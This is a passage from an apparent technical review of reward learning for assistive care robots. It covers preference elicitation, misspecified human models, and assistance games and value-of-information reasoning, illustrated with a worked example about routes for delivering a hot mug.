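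These clarifications made the masks better overall. With them, 71% of the parts that the language model marked as relevant really were, up from 53% with the vague instructions. But the model found only 88% of the relevant parts, compared with 91% for vague instructions and 100% for clear ones. Missing a relevant part is probably the worse mistake in care, because training then teaches the robot to ignore that part. When an instruction is vague and the stakes are high, the robot should probably ask what the person meant.

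Two experts also gave 1,200 demonstrations of 50 assigned preferences by guiding a real arm by hand. Hwang and colleagues used the learned rewards to choose among recorded trajectories. Compared with LC-RL, Masked IRL lost 45% less reward with the language model's masks and 59% less with perfect ones. This shows that the method can handle imperfect human movements. Because the preferences were assigned, it doesn't show how well people express their own.

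### Features that someone neglected or nobody listed

People can't attend to everything at once. A caregiver who concentrates on keeping a mug upright may carry it past a laptop at varying distances across demonstrations. The robot can't infer from these distances whether the caregiver doesn't care about the laptop or was too focused on the mug.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give each feature its own β. A feature with a β near zero barely influenced the demonstrations, so they contain almost no information about its weight. To find such features, the robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Features that people control carefully tend to vary less than those they neglect. Since some features naturally vary more than others, the robot compares this variation with that in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator either attended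 to the feature or ignored it.

A language model first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant. The robot then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. When it learns the reward, it relies on the new demonstrations for the neglected feature and on the old ones for the other features.

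The mug example shows a weakness of this approach. The caregiver made eight deliveries along route B and two along route A. Each trip along A has two fewer moves and two more close moves than a trip along B, so the number of moves and the number of close moves have the same variance, 0.71, and the robot can't infer which feature the caregiver was attending to. Merker and colleagues note that their method treats features as varying independently, which they often don't.

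In simulations with known rewards, asking targeted questions generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. The researchers then asked 12 people, with a mean age of 28.5, to guide a real robot arm. They told everyone to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people, so the true reward was again known. Before the new demonstrations, the robot named the neglected feature, showed its current best attempt, or gave no guidance.

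With the full range of rewards scaled to 1, naming the feature improved the result by 0.021, while the other two conditions made it worse by 0.016 and 0.018. These changes are small, and much of the benefit came from how the algorithm weighted the demonstrations. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature still changed what people did. They mostly reported focusing on it, whereas people who watched the robot's attempt often misidentified the problem. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether the robot could detect neglected features in real people's demonstrations.

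Explanations also didn't significantly reduce the participants' workload. Five participants preferred explanations, five preferred to watch the robot's attempt and two preferred no guidance.

This method can only find neglected features that are already on the robot's list, so it can't find distance from the laptop if nobody included it. One sign of a missing feature is that none of the known features explains a person's feedback well. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes earlier work by Bobu and colleagues that uses this sign, and a related method for teaching the missing feature. In this method, the person moves the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly over the laptop, to a place where it is weak. A neural network then learns a feature that decreases along the way.

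If a cup is next to the laptop, however, the arm moves away from both. Ngui and colleagues therefore let the person move the objects instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person edits the scene until the motion is acceptable, so the correction can only be due to the object that moved. In their test with a cup beside the laptop, no model trained on arm movements learned that the laptop was the object that mattered. When the laptop moved instead, one model learned a feature close to the true one, while two others learned to avoid too large an area.

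The researchers made all these corrections themselves, already knowing the correct feature. They haven't yet tested whether other people find it natural to correct a scene. Someone who can't push a robot arm may not be able to move a laptop either, but people can make the corrections in virtual or augmented reality, which might take less strength.

### Features that depend on context

Even when the list contains the right features, giving each one a fixed weight can be too rigid. Suppose the resident's mug is full on half of all days and half full on the others. She chooses route B on 95% of the full days and 65% of the half-full days, which averages 80%. The difference w_c − w_t is then 1.472 on full days and 0.310 on half-full days. A single estimate based on the 80% average would be 0.693, which underestimates how much she minds closeness when the mug is full.

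Learning a separate reward for every level of fullness would take a lot of data. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) keeps the weights fixed and lets the context change the features. With w_t = 0.558, the resident's w_c is 2.03 on days when the mug is full and 0.868 on days when it is half full. The robot can keep w_c at 2.03 and count a close move with a half-full mug as 0.43 of a close move with a full one. If she later cares less about speed, the robot can change w_t without relearning the effect of fullness.

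To learn these adjusted features, the robot shows the person two situations and asks which one better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the laptop. The person judges only that feature, not which situation they prefer overall. They can also say that the two are equal, for example when the feature is distance from a stove and the stove is off in both.

In simulations with known rewards, this approach needed a tenth as many preference questions as existing methods to reach the same accuracy. With only 5 to 10 preference questions, it was up to 15% more accurate. These figures don't include the 100 questions that taught the robot how context affects one feature, or the 300 that taught it about three. The existing methods had the same number of preliminary questions, so the comparison is fair, but a real person would have to answer all of those preliminary questions. The learned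 features also sometimes failed in the simplest cases, such as when the cup was empty, because randomly chosen questions rarely covered them.

Twelve people aged 22 to 65 then taught the robot how far to stay from a person depending on how sharp a utensil is, and how far to stay from a stove depending on how hot it is. Their true preferences were unknown, so they rated the results themselves. They preferred the adjusted features to the original ones, and their ratings rose up to about 50 questions per feature, then levelled off.

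Their answers also support personalisation. Six of the 12 shared the same general preference about sharp utensils, and the other six described five different variations, so a standard setting would have suited only about half of them.

### Preferences in people's own words

The participants in most of these studies had no reported disability. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* is an exception. Its 10 participants had partial or complete paralysis, from causes such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), spinal cord injury and stroke, and limited use of their arms. They watched videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal in a kitchen, and then gave their preferences about its speed, notifications and distance in three ways:

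- a questionnaire in which they chose settings for seven situations
- comparisons between pairs of settings, with a limit of 30 minutes
- comments in their own words, spoken or typed.

The questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and the comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds. Full coverage with comparisons would have required 153 answers, but participants gave only about 41 before time ran out. They also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. They rated comments as easier than comparisons on every scale.

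The difference between comments and the questionnaire was less clear. Comments scored better on mental demand, physical demand and performance, but slightly worse on average for effort and frustration. The researchers attribute the worse scores to one participant who was exhausted from doing the comparisons just before. Without that person, comments scored better on both. With only ten participants, one person can easily change the result in either direction.

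The study also put comparisons at a disadvantage, because the robot had to ask about every pair. A robot that chose its questions by information gain would need to ask fewer. The researchers argue that even fewer questions would be too many for people with severe impairments, but they didn't test this.

A language model sorted each comment into categories from occupational therapy and turned it into rules, such as keeping more distance when approaching the person's weaker side. Participants generally agreed with the rules, and three occupational therapists judged them safe and faithful to what people had said. But the researchers didn't compare the robot's final behaviour with the results of the other two methods, and they had no known true preference to check it against.

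The output is also a set of decision trees, not a reward function. A rule can specify how far away the robot should stop, but not how much delay the person would accept for an extra metre of distance. The robot needs that trade-off to plan an unfamiliar route. Comments could narrow down which features matter, and a few well-chosen comparisons could then be used to estimate their weights. This combination seems promising for care, but none of these studies tested it with disabled people.

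### The effort of answering

Every extra kind of evidence takes up someone's time, and the amount varies enormously:

| Study | Feedback from each person | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ramella and colleagues | 12 comparisons | About 9 minutes of walking |
| Forsey-Smerek and colleagues | 250 comparisons, including 50 for practice | 70 to 90 minutes, including instructions and ratings |
| *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, comparisons | About 41 comparisons | 30 minutes |
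| *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, comments | 73 words on average | 6 minutes 16 seconds |

Fatigue is a problem for accuracy as well as comfort, because a tired person may answer more randomly. Short sessions spread over several days would help, although preferences can change between sessions.

Comparisons also rely on memory. Ramella and colleagues kept their trials short partly so that participants wouldn't forget the first setting while trying the second. Someone with dementia may still forget it, or may choose whichever option came last. Showing two pictures side by side could help someone choose between routes, but not between two ways of being helped to walk.

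The best format also depends on how someone communicates. Comments suit people who speak or type easily, as everyone in the paralysis study could. The system worked with mildly slurred speech, but the researchers didn't test it with people who have severe speech impairments. Answering a comparison takes only one of two signals, so a person who can't speak might answer by looking at one side of a screen or using a sip-and-puff switch, which responds to breath. *Improving through Interaction* lists both input methods as subjects for future research.

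Such devices make mistakes, and the robot has to allow for them. Suppose the resident's switch registers the wrong answer 10% of the time. When she chooses the shorter version of route B, the probability that she enjoys waiting falls from 33% to 8%, whereas with an error-free switch it would fall to 1%. A second identical answer brings it down to about 1%, so the robot can largely make up for the unreliable switch by asking twice. If the robot doesn't account for these errors, a single wrong signal could lead it to infer that she probably likes to wait. But asking twice doubles the work for someone who may already find each answer tiring, so the robot also has to consider whether a question is worth asking.

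A caregiver could spare the resident effort by answering the robot's questions for her. But the robot would then be learning what the caregiver thinks the resident wants, so it should record the answers as the caregiver's. Someone whose speech is getting worse might prefer to teach the robot while talking is still easy and correct it later with simpler signals.

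## Wrong assumptions about how people act on their wishes

In the mug illustration, suppose the resident's husband brings the tea on the tray of his walking frame. His hips are sore and he would prefer route A, which is shorter, but the frame doesn't fit through a gap on that route, so he takes route B every day. He would have to take route B whatever his preferences were, so his trips provide no evidence about w_c, which here measures how much he minds carrying a hot mug close to her face.

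A robot that assumes he is free to choose will reach a conclusion anyway. Suppose it starts with three equally likely possibilities. Given a free choice, he would take B 80% of the time because he minds closeness more than delay, 50% because he has no preference, or 20% because he minds delay more. Repeated trips along B change the robot's beliefs as follows:

| Trips along B | Minds closeness more | No preference | Minds delay more (the truth) |
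|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 53% | 33% | 13% |
| 5 | 91% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 0.0001% |

This is misspecification, a mismatch between the model used for inference and the way the person or the world works. It differs from ambiguity, where several rewards fit the behaviour equally well and a careful robot stays unsure. With misspecification, the robot becomes more certain of the wrong answer the longer it watches. Checking its predictions won't reveal the mistake, because it correctly predicts that he will take route B tomorrow. If a robot narrow enough for route A later takes over the deliveries, it will still take the longer route unnecessarily.

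### Other explanations for a choice

A useful test is whether the person would have acted differently if they had wanted something else. The husband would have done the same thing. Many other choices in care also depend only partly, or not at all, on what the person wants.

Someone with a tremor may ask for half a mug of tea, even if she wants more, because she would spill a full one. A robot that can hold a full mug steady for her shouldn't conclude from this request that she likes small drinks.

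Pain is less clear-cut. If a woman never reaches for the top shelf because her shoulder hurts, she does want to avoid reaching, and a reward function that penalises reaching is right about her own movements. But the robot would be wrong to infer that she doesn't want the things on the shelf, since she might be glad to have someone fetch them.

Forgetting can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose the resident prefers route A and asks for it 80% of the time when she remembers both routes, but on half of all days she forgets that route A exists and asks for B. Overall, she asks for B on 60% of days, so maximum entropy IRL estimates w_c − w_t at 0.203 instead of the correct −0.693.

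A person's false beliefs can make a preference look stronger than it is. Suppose a caregiver values avoiding a spill at 10 points and thinks that crossing the rug causes one 3 times in 10, when the true figure is 1 in 10. The caregiver acts as if each crossing loses 3 points. A robot that knows the true odds, and assumes the caregiver does too, can explain this only with a spill penalty of 30 points.

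A habit may have begun years ago for a reason that no longer applies. The resident may still ask for route B because a table used to block route A, and nobody has suggested switching since the table was removed.

If a caregiver on a short-staffed shift takes route A on 9 deliveries out of 10, the estimate is −1.099. This may accurately describe what the caregiver wanted on that shift, but the robot makes a mistake if it applies the estimate to a quiet afternoon or treats it as the resident's wish.

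The economists' usual model of unseen influences doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes a new, independent influence on each occasion, and the gap on route A is equally narrow every day.

### Options the person never had

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about the choice set, the options a person could have chosen. In one example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

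They tested this with simulated people who demonstrated paths across four 20-by-20 grids, where the reward depended on reaching a goal, avoiding lava and the time taken. In 24 trials of each kind, they gave the robot a wrong choice set and measured how much reward it lost compared with a robot that had the right one:

| Could the person choose the best option? | Robot's mistake | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
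| Yes | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person doesn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person doesn't have | 0.228 |
| No | Both | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the robot often behaved just as well with the wrong choice set. But the largest loss in the bottom row was 24.7. Losses like this occur when the person picks the best of a few poor options, but every other option in the robot's choice set is better. The robot then infers the opposite of what the person wants, because they seem to have chosen the worst option.

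Freedman and colleagues found this reversal only in the bottom row, but they assume that the person has at least two options. The husband has only one, so adding a single route that he can't use is enough to make his choice the worst on the robot's list.

From these results, Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large choice set, since extra options did little harm when the best one was actually available to the person. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend a small one for assistive robots. In their example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but controlling all the joints is difficult, and the best they can do is avoid tipping it over completely. A robot that compares this with every possible movement infers that the person wanted to spill some coffee.

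Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a robot can, at worst, become completely confident in the wrong reward if it overestimates what a perfectly rational person can do, but will learn nothing if it underestimates this. Their method therefore compares a demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, such as noisy versions of it. For example, if someone carries a cup of coffee and most of these other movements spill more, the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. Jonnavittula and Losey report that this worked better than existing methods in simulations and a user study. However, a robot that infers people meant something other than what they showed might also "correct" someone who tilts a cup on purpose.

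The two recommendations differ partly because Freedman and colleagues mainly considered average losses over randomly generated choice sets, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey considered the worst case. People with impairments will often be unable to demonstrate the best option, so underestimating their abilities is probably safer than overestimating them.

The robot can't learn users' limits just by waiting for more demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey consider someone who can tilt the cup or flip it over but strongly prefers tilting it. Even after 50 demonstrations, there is at most a 29% chance that the robot has seen the cup flipped.

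A robot can instead treat it as uncertain whether the husband can use route A. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that he can't. After ten trips along B, the probability that he minds closeness more than delay is 49%, compared with 99% for the robot that assumed he could use either route. After 20 trips it falls to 36%, because someone with a free choice would probably have taken route A at least once by then. More trips along B now make an obstacle on route A more probable, which someone can check with a tape measure.

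### Why behaviour cannot separate wishes from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that recordings of behaviour alone can never settle such questions. Their argument has five steps.

1. Behaviour depends on a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy: π = p(R). The planner contains everything about how the person acts on their wishes, including biases and false beliefs.
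2. The robot observes only π. Even if it knew π perfectly, it couldn't rule out any reward, because for every reward there is some planner that turns it into π.
3. In particular, three very different pairs of planner and reward always fit. The table below shows them for a resident who always asks for route B.
4. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because these three pairs are among the simplest that fit.
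5. The robot therefore needs assumptions about people that it can't get from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

| Planner | Reward that fits | What it implies about the resident |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants route B |
| Anti-rational, always picks the worst action | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants route A and always asks for the wrong one |
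| Indifferent, ignores the reward | 0 for everything | She has no wishes and asks for B regardless |

Observing her in a second room doesn't help here, although it separated w_t from w_c when the robot knew how she made choices. In that case, with a noisily rational resident, the robot found weights of 0.558 and 1.252. Weights of −0.558 and −1.252 predict exactly the same choices in both rooms for someone who favours worse options to the same degree. The same is true in every room, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged.

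The fourth step is the most surprising, because people usually dismiss far-fetched explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a fitting pair needs only one more instruction, to run the planner on the reward, to produce the policy. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. Given the policy, a few more lines can produce any of the three pairs in the table, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

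The true pair of planner and reward function is probably more complex, since it has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann present this greater complexity as a conjecture, and their other results hold only for what they call reasonable programming languages. But even if the true pair were simple, the reversed pair would be about as simple, because reversing it adds only two minus signs.

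Assuming that people are roughly rational is sensible, and it lets a robot rule out the possibility that a resident always asks for what she likes least. But it doesn't help when the robot is wrong about what a person can do, as with a husband who is perfectly rational and picks the best option he has.

The robot needs evidence about the person's planner that is independent of the choice it is trying to explain. This could be the width of their walking frame, a therapist's assessment of their grip, or their answer when asked whether the rug is slippery. Such evidence needs interpretation too. When a patient tells a therapist "I can't lift my arm any higher", the therapist still has to judge whether the limit is stiffness, pain or fear.

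### How much error the standard models tolerate

If a robot has to assume that people are roughly rational, it matters how rough the assumption can be. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mistakes each standard behavioural model can survive, given unlimited demonstrations:

| Model the robot assumes | It still finds the best policy if | It still ranks all policies correctly if |
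|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The model is exactly right | Never guaranteed, even if the model is right |
| Noisily rational | The person takes the best actions most often in every state | Only β is wrong |
| Causal entropy | Certain other conditions hold, which have no simple description | Only the weight on randomness is wrong |

The middle row is fairly encouraging. The distracted resident, who says the wrong letter on 20% of days, meets the condition, so the robot will still learn that B is better. The forgetful resident fails the condition because she prefers A but asks for B more often, and the husband fails it because he never takes his preferred route.

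None of the three models can guarantee the best policy if the robot is wrong about the person's discount factor or the transition probabilities. Suppose a patient must decide whether to do a painful exercise today for a benefit 30 days from now. If she discounts by 5% a day, she will skip it unless the benefit is worth at least 4.7 times the discomfort. A robot that assumes she discounts by 1% a day will infer from the skipped exercise that the benefit is worth less than 1.4 times the discomfort to her. If she actually values the benefit at four times the discomfort, the robot will have ruled out the correct value.

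In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the resulting error in the inferred reward on the STARC scale, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Any mistake about discounting or transition probabilities, however small, can leave the inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true one. They also show that two rewards can be almost as far apart as the scale allows and still produce nearly identical behaviour.

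The mug example suggests that this last result is less alarming than it sounds. A noisily rational resident chooses B 50.5% of the time if w_c − w_t is 0.01 and 49.5% of the time if it is −0.01. A slight error in the model or the counts is enough to confuse these two reward functions, which are at the maximum distance of 1 because they rank the routes in opposite orders. But the wrong route is only 0.02 points worse for her. The error matters more if the robot tells her family which route she prefers.

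Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct cases where a tiny error in the model leads to a huge error in the reward, but these involve a person whose behaviour deviates at exactly the actions the robot happened to record. Under an assumption that rules out such cases, they prove that

average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × error in the behavioural model

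Here c is a constant that is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model's probabilities predict what the person does. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error in the reward.

In simulations, Hong and colleagues gave demonstrators false beliefs about how their actions worked or made them short-sighted in their planning, and small errors in the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the model from a near-perfect player to one that copied the real players, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. That position was the only unknown in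 the reward, so the task was much easier than inferring several competing wishes.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, compare rewards by their parameter values, and rely on a main assumption that may or may not hold often. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations. The two groups also largely address different questions, since Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward, while Hong and colleagues consider a few parameters and fairly natural biases. For a robot whose reward depends on a few sensible features, small errors in the model of human behavior probably lead to small errors in the inferred reward.

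In care, the errors are often large. If a model predicts route B on 75% of days when the true figure is 80%, its error is 0.007. Given the husband's true reward, the model predicts B on 20% of days, but he takes it every day, so the error is 1.61, about 230 times as large. Hong and colleagues' result therefore gives little assurance in his case.

### Modelling and learning biases

Another approach is to build known biases into the behavioural model. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight departures from perfect rationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control over chance. They used 20 small random tasks, each with 64 possible rewards. When the robot wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its inferences from the behaviour could be worse than its prior beliefs.

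The robot often did much better when its model of the person included the right type of bias, even if the strength was wrong. For example, the model didn't need to capture exactly how short-sighted someone was. This is encouraging for care, where a therapist may know that a patient underestimates the risk of falling, but not by how much.

Chan and colleagues also found that a correctly modelled bias can make behaviour more informative. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed. The robot's prediction error, where lower is better, was 1.383 for the seven-step planners and 0.690 for the three-step planners. Ignoring the behaviour would have scored 1.386, so the robot learned almost nothing from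 the seven-step planners. These figures assume that the robot knew exactly how far ahead each driver planned.

A designer can't list every bias in advance, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They trained a neural network on 8,000 simulated policies in 14-by-14 grids. One version learned the planner from 7,000 tasks where it knew the reward, and then inferred the reward in the rest. Another knew none of the rewards but started from a planner trained to behave optimally. The researchers then planned with each inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned, averaged over 12 kinds of demonstrator:

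| How the robot modelled the demonstrator | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, with some known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the planner helped, but the network planned rather inaccurately. With an optimal demonstrator, the version that knew some rewards earned 86.9%, while an exact planning program earned 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their full results are more mixed, because the exact program did badly with several of the noisy demonstrators and averaged only 71.9%.

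The bottom row is the most relevant to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without the initial assumption of rationality, the network learned almost nothing useful about the reward, yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly in new grids, against 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner.

No home can supply thousands of demonstrations, but a few tasks with known goals could still be useful. A therapist could ask the husband to bring the mug by the shortest route he can manage. If he still takes route B, the robot can infer that he probably can't take route A. Asking someone to touch a target on a screen would show how much their hand shakes when they are trying to hold it still.

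The main difficulty is that Shah and colleagues assume people plan the same way in similar tasks. But a person's tremor may be worse with a hot drink than with a touchscreen, and someone with dementia may remember two routes in the morning and only one by evening.

Models that account for people's biases, and models of human choice learned from data, have not become standard. In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust still describe the goal of both IRL and its economic counterpart as inferring people's preferences from their choices, assuming that people choose rationally.

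### Evidence from people with impairments

Most of this research did not involve people with impairments. The experiments by Shah, Freedman, Chan and their colleagues were all simulations, and the people who landed the spacecraft for Hong and colleagues were members of research labs at UC Berkeley.

The studies that included people with impairments were not designed to test whether a robot confuses inability with preference. CARESSER learned its reward from a therapist, and Lin and Cook checked their weights against diagnoses, not against what the residents wanted.

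The participants in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* averaged 48.1 out of 91 on a standard measure of physical independence, and they gave no demonstrations. For preferences that people can put into words, learning without demonstrations avoids wrong assumptions about how people act on their wishes.

A direct test would be to infer a reward from what people with impairments do, remove an obstacle, and see whether their choices match that reward. For the husband, the robot could offer to carry the mug along route A while he walks behind with nothing on his tray. Researchers could also ask people what they had wanted all along, but Chan and colleagues warn that such answers can be biased too. If the husband has told himself for years that he likes the long way round, both his trips and his answer might mislead the robot.

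## Deciding how to help when the reward is uncertain

A robot that can't tell how much a resident minds having a hot mug near her face still has to choose a route. It can use the probabilities from Bayesian IRL to decide whether to act, ask or hold back.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave this problem its standard form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their model, now usually called an assistance game, is an MDP with two players, a person and a robot, whose actions both affect what happens next. The reward is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's action, and θ stands for the person's wishes, such as the weights w_t and w_c.

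Only the person knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible value. Each sees what the other does, and both receive the person's reward. This differs from giving the robot the person's wishes as its own. If someone's behaviour in the morning shows that they want coffee, the robot should bring them coffee, not try to get coffee for itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot and the person can follow an optimal joint strategy using only the current state, the robot's beliefs about θ, and the person's own knowledge of θ. Finding that strategy means solving a partially observable MDP whose states pair every state of the world with every possible θ, so the computation quickly becomes enormous.

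In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help someone build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier researchers had solved games with fewer than 20. A simulated person working alone completed 71% of the house with 200 actions. With the assistant, the pair completed 80%, and the person needed 158 actions. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

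This makes it somewhat less doubtful that assistance games can work outside toy problems. But a care robot can make mistakes that can't be undone, such as scalding someone, whereas a misplaced block in Minecraft takes one action to remove. The assistant also needs an accurate model of how people act, which is harder to get for people with impairments.

### Teaching and doing

Ordinary IRL assumes that the demonstrator acts as if no robot were watching. In an assistance game, the person may do better by giving up some reward now to teach the robot something useful for later.

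Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that this person prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

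In a simulation, 500 people with different rewards each steered a robot around a grid while it learned their reward by maximum entropy IRL. When the reward had three features, the robot later lost 11.3 points on average if the person had demonstrated the best behaviour, and 0.2 if the person had chosen an instructive path. With ten features, the losses were 16.1 and 4.3.

People also teach this way. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 59 people to move to one of three goals on a grid. Those who knew a partner would learn from their path chose the more revealing route on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task. In a second experiment, the teachers took detours to cross safe coloured tiles and sometimes walked in loops over them. A standard IRL algorithm learned more from these paths than from the efficient ones.

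A caregiver who is teaching a robot might swing a mug through a very wide arc to show that it should stay away from the resident's face. A robot that mistakes this for an ordinary delivery could conclude that delay doesn't matter.

In some games, a robot that assumes the person is only doing the task can't be corrected at all. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example with building blocks. The robot initially assigns a 30% probability to the person wanting structure X and 70% to structure Y. The person wants X and puts a block at the side. This is the only good move for X but one of two equally good moves for Y, so the robot's probability for X rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 46%. Y is still more likely, so the robot completes it. The person's only other sensible move, a block on top, would also have led to Y.

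If a person puts a block at the side of a structure, their goal could be X or Y, whereas putting it on top could only mean Y. A robot that assumes the person is trying to teach it would expect someone who wanted Y to put the block on top, so it takes the block at the side as a sign of X. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games, one round of such reasoning reveals the person's goal. They tested this on a simple block-building task, and a care task may not belong to that class.

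A robot can also make the opposite mistake and see a lesson where there isn't one. *Literal or Pedagogic Human* (2019) proves that, in the game it studies, a robot does worse when it mistakes someone simply doing a task for a teacher than when it mistakes a teacher for someone simply doing the task. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that expecting to be taught makes a robot more responsive to the person, even if the assumption is wrong. In a home, the robot may not need to guess, because the caregiver could tell it when a lesson starts and ends. It could then treat everything else as ordinary behaviour.

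### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the robot has the correct value of w_t, which is 1. It assigns a 70% probability to the resident minding closeness a lot (w_c = 3) and a 30% probability to her not minding it (w_c = 0).

| Plan | If w_c = 3 (70%) | If w_c = 0 (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −10 | −4 | −8.2 |
| Route B | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Ask, then take the better route | −6 | −4 | −5.4, minus the cost of asking |

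If the robot doesn't ask, it should take route B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that will learn nothing more should act as if the average of its beliefs were true. Here the average w_c is 2.1, which gives route A the same value of −8.2.

Knowing the answer first raises the average reward from −6 to −5.4, so asking is worthwhile if the question itself lowers the reward by less than 0.6. Each move of delay lowers it by 1 point, so answering has to bother the resident less than waiting for 0.6 of a move would. Few questions are that little trouble for a single mug of tea. But if the answer stays valid for 30 afternoons, it is worth 18 points, and the robot should probably ask on the first day.

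The value of a question also depends on how reliable the answer is. If 10% of her answers come out wrong, for example because of a faulty switch, a question is worth only 0.26. If more than about 18% come out wrong, it is worth nothing, because the robot should take route B whatever the answer is.

This way of choosing questions differs from choosing them by information gain. Asking whether w_c is 3 or 5 could provide a lot of information, but route B is better in both cases, so the answer wouldn't help with this delivery.

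*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built on this principle. It uses a language model to list possible meanings of a request, simulate the user's answer to a question and estimate how much the answer would improve the plan. It asks only if the improvement exceeds a penalty for asking, which the user can set. In a test of household planning, its plans satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6% better than an assistant that always asked.

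These experiments support the method of choosing questions, but they used language models in place of human users, and language models don't get tired. Other evidence is needed to estimate how much a question burdens a frail person.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also consider users who can correct the assistant after it acts. In the mug example, the robot could set off along route B and let the resident call out if she would rather it came straight over. If calling out lowers the reward by 0.5, the average reward is 0.7 × (−6) + 0.3 × (−4.5) = −5.55. Asking every time lowers the reward by 0.3 and gives an average of −5.7, so it is better for the robot to act and be corrected.

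This plan relies on her to speak up. A resident who is drowsy, or who doesn't like to make a fuss, may say nothing, and the robot would treat her silence as approval.

### Average and worst case

A robot can also choose the plan whose worst possible result is least bad. In the example, this is again route B, whose worst result is −6, compared with −10 for route A. The two rules lead to different choices when the robot is fairly sure that she doesn't mind closeness. If the chance that w_c = 3 is only 10%, route A averages −4.6, so a robot that maximises the average takes it. A robot using the worst-case rule still takes route B, however small that chance is.

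*Learning to Be Cautious* (2021) studies a family of rules in between. Under a k-of-N rule, the robot draws N reward functions from its beliefs and plans for the average of the k worst. Suppose one draw out of ten has w_c = 3. With k = 1, route A scores −10 and the robot takes route B. With k = 5, route A scores −5.2 and the robot takes it. By choosing k, the designer decides how much delay the resident has to accept to avoid an unlikely discomfort.

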